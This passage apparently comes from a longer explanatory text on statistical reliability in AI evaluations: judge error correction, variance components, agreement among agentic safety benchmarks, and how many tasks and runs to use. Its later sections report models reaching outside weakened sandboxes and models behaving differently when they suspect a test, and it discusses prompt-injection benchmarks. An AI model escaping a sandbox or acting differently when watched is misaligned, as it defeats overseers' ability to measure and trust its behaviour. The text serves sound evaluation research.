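The correction also makes the result less certain. The judged pass rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, which the correction raises to 2.2 by dividing by 0.70. Uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, each estimated from only 100 runs, brings the total to 4.2. The 95% interval widens from 52–58% to 42–58%. Without more human labels, judging more runs cannot bring the standard error below 3.6 points.

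If the 200 human-marked runs in this example are a random sample of the same evaluation, the human marks alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge score. Their pass rate is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. A simpler correction is more precise than either. In the sample, the judge's pass rate is 55% and the human one is 50%, so the evaluator subtracts 5 points from the judge's pass rate on the 1,000 other runs. This also gives 50%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the human-marked sample has a different mix of passes and failures from the evaluation.

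*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human labels to correct several models' scores if the judge's errors differ between models. Suppose models A and B both have a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge accepts 90% of each model's true passes but also 30% of A's failures and 20% of B's. A gets a judged score of 60% and B gets 55%. Correcting both with the figures from the table above would increase this false gap from 5 points to 7. To remove the gap, the evaluator needs human labels for each model.

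All of these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that human raters agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. If they agreed no better than Messing's nine raters, one human label per run would be a poor standard, and part of the judge's measured error would come from the human labels.

The same arithmetic applies to test suites and state checks, whose errors developers can often find with less effort. A grader is too strict if it fails a reference solution and too lenient if it passes a deliberately broken copy. *GameEngineBench* includes such broken copies. Because the checker is deterministic, one repair fixes the error in every later run, whereas a new version of a language-model judge may need a new set of human labels.

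## What is known for safety benchmarks

Most of the variance components so far come from capability tests. A safety benchmark gives a model opportunities to do something harmful, such as following an attacker's instructions hidden in an email, and measures how often it does. Readers often treat the result as an absolute level ("this model misbehaves in 3% of cases"), so scenario difficulty and grader strictness matter even when they are the same for every model.

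### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy set tests whether a model agrees with an opinion because the user holds it. The fourth set mixes harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

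Each model answered every question in a direct call and in three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason, use a tool and reason again. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the results. After exclusions, the analysis covers 60,112 responses.

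Benchmark choice explains 15.1% of the variation in the verdicts, and scaffold choice explains 0.5%. Both figures are main effects, so they describe score levels, not rankings. The benchmark share is large because "safe" means something different on each benchmark. In direct calls, the models were truthful on 83.5% of TruthfulQA questions but resisted the user's opinion on only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

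Scaffolds account for a small share of the variance partly because opposite effects cancel. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average over all models rose by only 0.4 points.

Here are the shares of safe responses over all four benchmarks, in percent, for the five models with complete data. (Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results, because the provider served a different version of the model.)

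| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Llama 4 ranks last with direct calls but second with map-reduce, because the other four models lose between 6 and 16 points while its own score hardly changes.

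Much of that loss comes from how map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions. The calls that answer the parts almost never include the answer options, and only the final call receives the whole question. In a test on 200 questions, adding the options to every call recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. A developer who deploys map-reduce would still see the lower scores, but those scores are weak evidence that the scaffold makes a model less safe in other kinds of work.

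### Question format and scoring rules

The study also used 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The open-ended versions gave safer results by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. Since a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, the gaps combine the effects of format and grader.

On sycophancy, the question format also changed the order of the top two models. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% on multiple-choice questions but trailed it by 60% to 75% on open-ended ones. With only 70 questions, each 15-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points, so either could be partly luck. The 30-point swing between formats is about 2.6 times its own standard error, so it is harder to explain by luck.

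The study used a language-model judge to detect refusals. The common shortcut of searching for keywords such as "I can't" would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Scaffolds make models write out more of their reasoning, which the keyword rule misclassifies as partial compliance with a harmful request. This is an interaction between scaffold and grader, so it doesn't cancel when someone compares two scaffolds under the same grader.

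A software error can distort scores more than any of these effects. In the study's tests of three commercial frameworks, a faulty search pattern in the code that extracts answers caused a 48-point gap on the control questions about AI facts. Such an error repeats identically on every run, so it would not have widened any error bar. Reading the raw responses next to their scores revealed the error.

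### Why five models give so wide an interval

The study's generalizability analysis, with scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets, gave an Eρ² of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The combined score would be useless for ranking at the bottom of that interval and good enough for most purposes at the top.

Adding more questions would hardly narrow this interval, because the model component is estimated from only five models. If universe scores follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five of them has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, even if each score were known exactly. With 50 models, the interval would run from 0.70 to 1.55 times the estimate.

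With the data in the table above, Eρ² depends heavily on one model. If the four benchmarks are fixed and only scaffolds vary, the mean-square method gives a model variance of 25 squared percentage points and a model×scaffold variance of 13, so Eρ² is 0.89 for an average over four scaffolds. But Opus 4.6 scores about 10 points above the next model on average, and without it the estimated model variance is slightly negative, which makes Eρ² zero. A bootstrap that redraws five models with replacement leaves out Opus 4.6 in about a third of the redraws, so an interval that reaches zero is expected.

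The drop in Eρ² from 0.89 with fixed benchmarks to 0.251 with random ones also suggests that most of the error arises because different benchmarks favour different models. If all of it did, using 12 benchmarks instead of four would raise Eρ² to about 0.50, which would still be a poor basis for a single safety ranking.

These results don't transfer directly to agents that work for hours with real tools. The benchmarks are sets of questions, and the only tools were a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad. The models used a tool in only 24% of the ReAct responses, and without tool use, ReAct is a single model call with a different prompt. A scaffold has many more ways to affect safety when the agent can delete files or send emails, so the 0.5% figure is probably too low for such agents.

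### Do agentic safety benchmarks agree?

If agentic safety benchmarks all measured one general trait, they would rank models similarly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover harmful requests from users, instructions that attackers hide in the agent's data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal.

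Agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so the agreement was slightly below chance. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.20 between pairs of rankings. If the true average correlation were even 0.3, the expected W would be about 0.48.

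Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code. R-Judge gives the model a record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to hidden instructions. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks in several steps. Only five models completed the AgentDojo test, but 18 have results on the other three. These four models show how much the rankings differ (1 is safest):

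| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B is the safest on AgentHarm and close to the least safe on InjecAgent. Across all 18, the rank correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.38 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.24 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Each has a standard error of about 0.24, so none is clearly different from zero. Their average is 0.05, which implies a generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) of about 0.14 for a ranking that combines all three benchmarks.

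Because agreement between the benchmarks is low, an evaluator should treat each one as a fixed test of one behaviour and report it separately. Low agreement doesn't make any of them wrong, since a model can be good at ignoring hidden instructions and still help a user who openly asks for something harmful.

The study by Wang and colleagues also shows that correlations between benchmarks can easily mislead when few models are tested. Across their first seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which would suggest that models that recognised safe behaviour were more willing to do harm. Across 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The estimate from all 18 is still fragile, since leaving out one developer's models moves it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending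 on the developer.

### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark can rank models consistently and still reward the wrong behaviour. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share *u* of records that really are unsafe. Its score is:

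F1 = 2*u* ÷ (1 + *u*)

In R-Judge, *u* is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690 without reading the records. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini, which recognised 97% of the safe records, scored only 0.702. The program would get the same score on every run, so it would appear perfectly reliable in a study of run-to-run variance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

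The choice of metric also affects what the differences between models mean. F1 on R-Judge correlates at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe correlates at only 0.16. A high Eρ² for F1 could therefore mean that the benchmark reliably ranks models by something close to general knowledge.

AgentHarm has a similar ambiguity. Its safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, regardless of whether it refuses, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. This may partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.89, though the similarly weak Mistral-Nemo scored only 0.35. There is also evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to help with harm. Across 19 models, its score had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate set of forbidden requests after adjusting for knowledge,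 but the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97).

Invalid outputs can also distort a score. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models, and the reported robustness score covers only valid outputs. For the model at 39%, the score excludes 61% of its outputs.

### Runs, judges and auditors

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied safety scoring for organisations that have no suitable benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. In their tool SimpleAudit, one language model, the auditor, plays a user and probes the tested model over several turns. A judge then grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4, and the tool converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times for each combination of tested model, auditor and judge.

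For models with normal safety training, the score from one run differed from the ten-run mean by an average of 8.3 points, and the mean of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores stabilise to within about a point by ten runs. However, the nine runs are also included in the ten-run mean, and if runs are independent, this overlap alone would reduce the difference from 8.3 to 0.9.

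After correction for the overlap, a single run typically differs from the long-run average by 8.7 points, and the average of ten runs by 2.8 points. The difference between two models with ten runs each then has a standard error of about 5 points. The paper's Norwegian case study relies on differences of 5 to 20 points. If those models vary as much between runs, only differences of about 10 points or more are clearly larger than run-to-run noise.

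Judge size matters most for serious failures. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a passing or low-severity grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as severe failures. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it judged again. These rates measure agreement with GPT-5, which may also be wrong.

Most benchmarks have no equivalent of the auditor. Gautam and colleagues found that the auditor accounted for about as much of the variance as the judge did, and that its share was harder to remove. Judges differed mostly in how high they scored overall, and that difference cancels when the same judge scores both models being compared. Changing the auditor changes the questions, which can expose one model's faults more than another's.

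The studies that report their set-ups in most detail each leave at least one facet out:

| Study | Tasks | Runs per task | Scaffolds | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 2,617 questions | One | Direct call and three scaffolds | One per benchmark, with a sample rescored |
| Wang and colleagues | Three to four agentic benchmarks | One | Official code only | Official scorer only |
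| Gautam and colleagues | Eight scenarios, held fixed | Ten | One | Several judges |

None of the three crosses tasks, runs, scaffolds and graders on an agentic safety benchmark. An evaluator who wants a total error for such a benchmark has to take its components from studies of different models and behaviours. That total would still omit some interactions, such as the one between scaffold and grader that made the keyword rule fail.

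### Rare behaviour

Many of the behaviours that matter most for safety are rare in current models. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

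For two models with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula gives the number of independent scenarios that each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

scenarios per model = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of scenarios:

| True rates | Scenarios per model |
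|---|---|
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 121,600 |
| 3.1% and 5.0% | 1,690 |
| 3.1% and 6.2% | 720 |
| 3.1% and 39% | 17 |

The formula is only approximate for samples as small as 17, but about 20 scenarios would be enough to show that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 in this test. No realistic number would show whether Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5. Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, as it does for capability tests, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the comparison would still require about 61,000 scenarios.

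A reliability coefficient would hide this problem. With 1,700 independent scenarios per model, the three rates give an Eρ² above 0.99 because Mythos 5 is so far from the other two, but the order of the two safest models would still be close to chance.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a recent Anthropic test that gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

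The results depend heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found there without a reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Distinguishing a rate of 0.6% from 1.6% takes about 1,700 scenarios, so Siren is just large enough for that comparison if its scenarios are independent.

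The scenarios probably aren't independent. Each of the 26 kinds of sandbox has about 65 scenarios, and a model that exploits a weakness in one may exploit it in many others of the same kind. A correlation of only 0.05 within each kind would give a design effect of 4.2, so 1,700 scenarios would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. The 95% interval for a rate of 3.1% would then run from about 1.4% to 4.8%.

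Repeating each scenario helps only if the model's behavior varies between runs. A misbehavior rate of 3.1% could mean that the model misbehaves in 3.1% of runs on every scenario, in which case extra runs are as informative as extra scenarios. Or it could mean that the model misbehaves every time on 3.1% of scenarios and never on the rest, in which case extra runs add nothing. Two runs per scenario are enough to tell these cases apart, because the model would misbehave in both runs on about 0.1% of scenarios in the first case and 3.1% in the second.

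Grader errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge misses 44% of violations, as the smallest judge in SimpleAudit does, and raises no false alarms. A true rate of 5.5% would then be measured as 3.1%. A judge that catches every violation but also flags 1% of harmless runs would turn a true rate of 2.1% into 3.1%. Either error is many times larger than the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

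A measured rate of zero does not show that the behaviour never occurs. When Anthropic combined three safeguards, the rate of unjustified use fell to 0% for five models. If a model shows no violations in *n* independent scenarios, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 1,700 scenarios that is 0.18%, or almost two violations per thousand similarly tempting scenarios. Ordinary work offers fewer temptations, and Anthropic warns against reading Siren's rates as the probability of misbehaviour in real use.

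### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and current models often suspect this. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

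In an invented example, a model breaks a rule in 3% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured rate is 0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 10% = 3.3%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, its rate in use is 9.7%. More scenarios would give a narrower interval around 3.3%.

The error would not show up in any variance component either. Every run is part of a test, so being tested is a facet with only one level, like the single scaffold in the earlier example, and its effect is included in each model's universe score.

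Comparing models does not remove this effect. Suppose a second model has the same two rates, 3% when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't, but suspects a test in only half of the test runs. Its measured rate is 6.5%, so it looks twice as dangerous as the first model, although the two might behave identically in use. A model that gets better at recognising tests can therefore appear to become safer.

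Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that believes nothing is real might also take more risks. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge with access to the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

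Comparing the runs in which a model suspects a test with the runs in which it does not has two weaknesses. An implausible scenario may cause both the suspicion and the unusual behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of suspicion. There may also be very few runs without suspicion. At AISI's 96% rate of suspicion, a test of 1,700 scenarios would leave 68 such runs, and finding no violations in 68 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.3%. A better design would vary how realistic the same scenario looks and measure whether the model's behaviour changes, which would give the missing facet a second level.

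## How many tasks, runs, scaffolds and graders are needed

A D study answers this question for one claim at a time:

1. State the claim: whether it concerns models or systems, whether it is about a ranking or a score level, and which conditions may change.
2. Take the variance components from a G study of similar models and tasks.
3. Divide each error component by the planned number of conditions for every facet in its name.
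4. Compute the coefficient, Eρ² for a ranking or Φ for a score level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other plans and compare their costs.

### Planning a ranking of models

Suppose the claim is that some models are better than others at agent tasks in general, whatever the benchmark or scaffold. HAL's pooled analysis gives these components, in squared log-odds:

| Component | Variance | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
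| Model | 0.608 | – |
| Benchmark×model | 0.270 | benchmarks |
| Model×scaffold | 0.130 | scaffolds |
| Benchmark×model×scaffold | 0.303 | benchmarks × scaffolds |
| Task×model | 0.774 | tasks |
| Residual | 3.29 | tasks × scaffolds |

"Tasks" here means the total over all benchmarks. With one benchmark, one scaffold and 50 tasks, the relative error variance is 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303 + 0.015 + 0.066 = 0.784, so

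Eρ² = 0.608 ÷ (0.608 + 0.784) = 0.44

The same calculation for other plans, with one run per task in each scaffold, gives:

| Benchmarks | Tasks in total | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 450 | 1 | 450 | 0.46 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.46 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 450 | 1 | 450 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 450 | 2 | 900 | 0.84 |

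These figures are approximate, and the order of the plans is more reliable than the second decimal place. The variances in the table are the squares of the average standard deviations, whereas Hardy and colleagues calculate the coefficient separately for each posterior draw. The components are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the model variance alone runs from about 0.27 to 1.14, which would move the 0.75 to between 0.57 and 0.85 if the other components stayed the same.

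A company that wants to rank systems on a single benchmark can use a much smaller evaluation, because every model and scaffold effect then counts as signal. The variances of these effects add up to 2.41 in the pooled analysis. The error variance is 5.13 divided by the number of tasks, so 20 tasks are enough for an Eρ² of 0.90.

### The limit on what tasks can do

Nine times as many tasks on one benchmark raise Eρ² by only 0.02. To see why, hold the benchmarks and scaffolds fixed and split the relative error variance into two parts. Call the terms that the number of tasks divides *T* ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tasks, and call everything else *F*:

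Eρ² = model ÷ (model + *F* + *T* ÷ *n*)

Each added task makes *T* ÷ *n* smaller, so Eρ² rises. But *T* ÷ *n* can't fall below zero and *F* doesn't change, so Eρ² can never exceed

model ÷ (model + *F*)

With one HAL benchmark and one scaffold, *F* is 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303 = 0.703, so the limit is 0.608 ÷ 1.311 = 0.46. *T* is 4.06, so the two parts of the error are about equal with six tasks. With more tasks than that, most of the error comes from terms that adding tasks cannot reduce.

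Hardy and colleagues also calculate the limit separately for each benchmark. In this table, the claim is about ranking models on that benchmark alone:

| Benchmark | Tasks now | Eρ² now | Eρ² with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
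| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The largest gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. SWE-bench Verified Mini has the same number of tasks but would gain only 0.009. On τ-bench, the residual of a single run is 11 times as large as the model component, so 50 tasks don't fully average it out. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the residual is smaller than the model component, and the main source of error is a model×scaffold interaction that adding tasks doesn't reduce.

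More tasks help when a benchmark has few of them, when single runs are noisy compared with the differences between models, and when scaffolds affect all models similarly. Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench 2.0 fit the last condition, with a limit of about 0.96 for one scaffold. Ten tasks would give an Eρ² of 0.85, and the full 89 would give 0.95. Both figures are slightly too high because Bulut did not estimate a task×model term. An evaluator who assumed HAL's limits on that benchmark would stop adding tasks too early.

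### Breadth or depth

With one scaffold, HAL's components reduce to a short formula for the relative error variance:

0.130 + 0.573 ÷ benchmarks + 4.06 ÷ tasks

Spreading the same total number of tasks over more benchmarks changes only the middle term. Adding a second benchmark reduces the error by 0.29, while going from 50 tasks to an unlimited number reduces it by 0.08.

Hardy and colleagues report that pooling nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 "at the same task budget". By the formula above, however, 0.44 corresponds to 50 tasks in total, and 0.75 to 50 tasks per benchmark, or 450 in total. Pooling still clearly raises the projected reliability when the total is held fixed, from 0.44 to 0.69 with 50 tasks and from 0.46 to 0.75 with 450.

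They fitted the same kind of model to a second dataset, the Harbor Index, which draws 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, and found the same pattern. This support is modest because only 13 of those benchmarks had the three or more tasks needed for the analysis, and reliability dropped when they raised the minimum to four or five.

The formula also assumes that a new benchmark is as informative as the existing ones and costs nothing to set up, and neither assumption is safe. Hardy and colleagues found that removing CORE-Bench Hard and refitting the pooled model reduced reliability more than removing any other benchmark did, mostly because models differ so clearly when run in that benchmark's own scaffold. Adding a benchmark on which every model scores about the same would do little to make the ranking more reliable.

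It is often more useful to start from a target and work backwards. For an Eρ² of 0.80, the relative error variance must be at most 0.152:

| Scaffolds | Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 25 | 300 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 360 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 165 |

A plan with one scaffold would need at least 27 benchmarks, because the model×scaffold term already takes up 0.130 and leaves almost no room for the other terms. A single benchmark can't reach the target, because its limit is 0.69 even with unlimited tasks and scaffolds.

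The task counts in this table are probably too low. The residual of 3.29 applies to an underlying continuous score, but a run shows only whether that score was above zero. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the information in one pass-or-fail result as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a pass, and the corresponding error variance is 1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]. The error variance is 4 when *p* is 50% and 9.5 when *p* is 12%, the chance that an average model passes an average HAL task. With 9.5 in place of 3.29, the second plan in the table needs about 16 tasks per benchmark instead of seven, but the limits for unlimited tasks stay the same.

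Adding very easy or very hard tasks is a waste of money. Under the same formula, a task that a model passes 99% of the time carries about 4% as much information as one it passes half the time.

### What the plans cost

Hardy and colleagues estimate that the full set of evaluations costs more than $47,000 at the prices on HAL's dashboard. A balanced plan, with equal numbers of tasks from each benchmark, would reach comparable reliability for about $19,000. About 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a less demanding target, an Eρ² of 0.71, which means the model variance is 2.5 times the relative error variance. That would cost $8,144, or 83% less than the full set.

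The target of 2.5 is in the middle of a range that laboratories use to decide whether an instrument has detected a substance. Hardy and colleagues present the range as a description, and nobody has shown that it suits benchmarks. An evaluator should choose the target based on the consequences of a wrong ranking.

The approximate formula gives an Eρ² of 0.73 for 14 tasks on each of nine benchmarks (126 tasks in total) in one scaffold. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.76, while running the original 126 tasks in a second scaffold as well would raise it to 0.82. Adding a second scaffold therefore improves Eρ² more than adding any number of tasks, but it requires 126 more runs per model and the engineering to make the scaffold work on all nine benchmarks. The published costs don't include that engineering.

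### Checking a smaller plan against the full results

Hardy and colleagues tested their projections by drawing random subsets of the existing tasks, 500 times for each size, and comparing each subset's ranking of the models with the full ranking:

| Tasks per benchmark | Average rank correlation | Same top model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 63% |

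With 15 tasks per benchmark, a model's rank still shifted by about four places out of 54 on average. That is precise enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a model is near the top, but not for one choosing between the third- and sixth-ranked models.

The check is also easier to pass than it looks, because the subset is part of the full set, and 30 tasks are nearly all of AssistantBench's 33. More importantly, both rankings come from the same benchmarks and scaffolds. If a scaffold suits one model unusually well, that model ranks too high in both, and their agreement counts as success. Eρ² is the square of the correlation between observed scores and universe scores, which are what the evaluator wants to know. When Eρ² is 0.75, that correlation is only 0.87, and a subset that reproduced the full set's observed scores perfectly would have the same error.

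A stricter test is whether a subset of tasks gives the right answer for each pair of systems. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results as if the evaluator had stopped early. At each point, the evaluator could declare a winner or leave the comparison open. Huang counted a subset as large enough if wrong decisions stayed within 5% in each direction, at most a quarter of the comparisons remained open, and the tasks covered all the benchmark's groups, such as repositories.

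AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and SWE-bench Lite fell short even at 95%. The last two figures are high partly because a one-task lead on the full benchmark counted as a real difference. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 percentage points instead, SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks. The saving depends on how small a difference the evaluator cares about. It also varies so much between benchmarks that a percentage from one is a poor guide to another.

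Choosing tasks by difficulty can reduce the number needed compared with choosing them at random. Bulut simulated an adaptive test on SWE-bench Verified that picks each new task to match the current estimate of the system's ability as closely as possible. After 25 tasks, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. The predicted score was off by 3.2 percentage points on average, while the plain pass rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0. The method requires reliable difficulty estimates from earlier systems. It also measures each system in its own scaffold, so ranking models still requires a second scaffold.

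### How many runs per task

Repeated runs do little to make a ranking of models across benchmarks more reliable. In the first plan, with one benchmark, one scaffold and 50 tasks, removing the whole residual would raise Eρ² only from 0.44 to 0.46. Repeats matter more when someone wants a precise score for one system on one kind of task.

In that case the best number of runs depends on prices. Let each new task cost a fixed amount to write and check, and let each run cost a further amount. With *n* tasks and *k* runs per task:

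cost = *n* × (task cost + *k* × run cost)

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

For a fixed budget, the best *k* is the one that makes the product of cost and variance smallest. The number of tasks cancels in that product, and only two of the remaining terms depend on *k*:

*k* × between-task variance × run cost + within-task variance × task cost ÷ *k*

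The first term grows with *k* and the second shrinks. Their product is the same for every *k*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives:

best *k* = √(within-task variance × task cost ÷ (between-task variance × run cost))

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym on SWE-bench Verified, the two variances are about equal, at 0.11 and 0.12. Suppose a run costs $2. If unused tasks are free, the formula gives zero, so the best choice is the minimum of one run per task. If an engineer has to write and verify each new task for $50, the formula gives 4.8, so five runs per task are best.

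*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs each under two prompts. The models wrote each program in a single step. The within-task variance was 0.28 times the between-task variance, because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. At that ratio, five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run.

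They also conclude that repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. At that ratio the formula gives one run per problem, but the number of runs must be whole, so two runs beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

Precision changes little near the optimum. In the $50 example, the standard error would be 2% larger with three runs per task than with five, and 19% larger with one. Repeating a given set of tasks can also improve precision only so much. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and by about 28% for DeepSWE-preview. The programming study used a temperature of 0.3 and no tools, so its ratio is probably too low for most agents.

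A few repeats are worthwhile even when the formula gives one run per task, because a single run of each task can't reveal the within-task variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, after which the evaluator can apply the formula and use the remaining budget for more tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the problem with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If all five results always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score with a fifth of the runs, but an evaluator with only one run per task can't know that they would agree.

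Giving noisier tasks more runs can make a score more precise without increasing the total number of runs. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 tasks always gave the same result and the other 20 each had a 50% chance of success. Five runs of every task gave a standard error of 1.0 point for those 100 tasks. One run of each stable task and 21 of each unstable one would also take 500 runs but would halve the standard error to 0.5. Nobody knows in advance which tasks are unstable, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) spends part of the budget on estimating each task's variance and gives the noisier tasks more of the remaining runs. This makes the score on a fixed set of tasks more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about new tasks.

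### Detecting a small improvement

Developers often want to know whether a new version of an agent is a few points better than the old one. A *power calculation* gives the number of runs needed to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula, with an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level:

runs of each version = 2 × (2.80 × standard deviation between runs ÷ improvement)²

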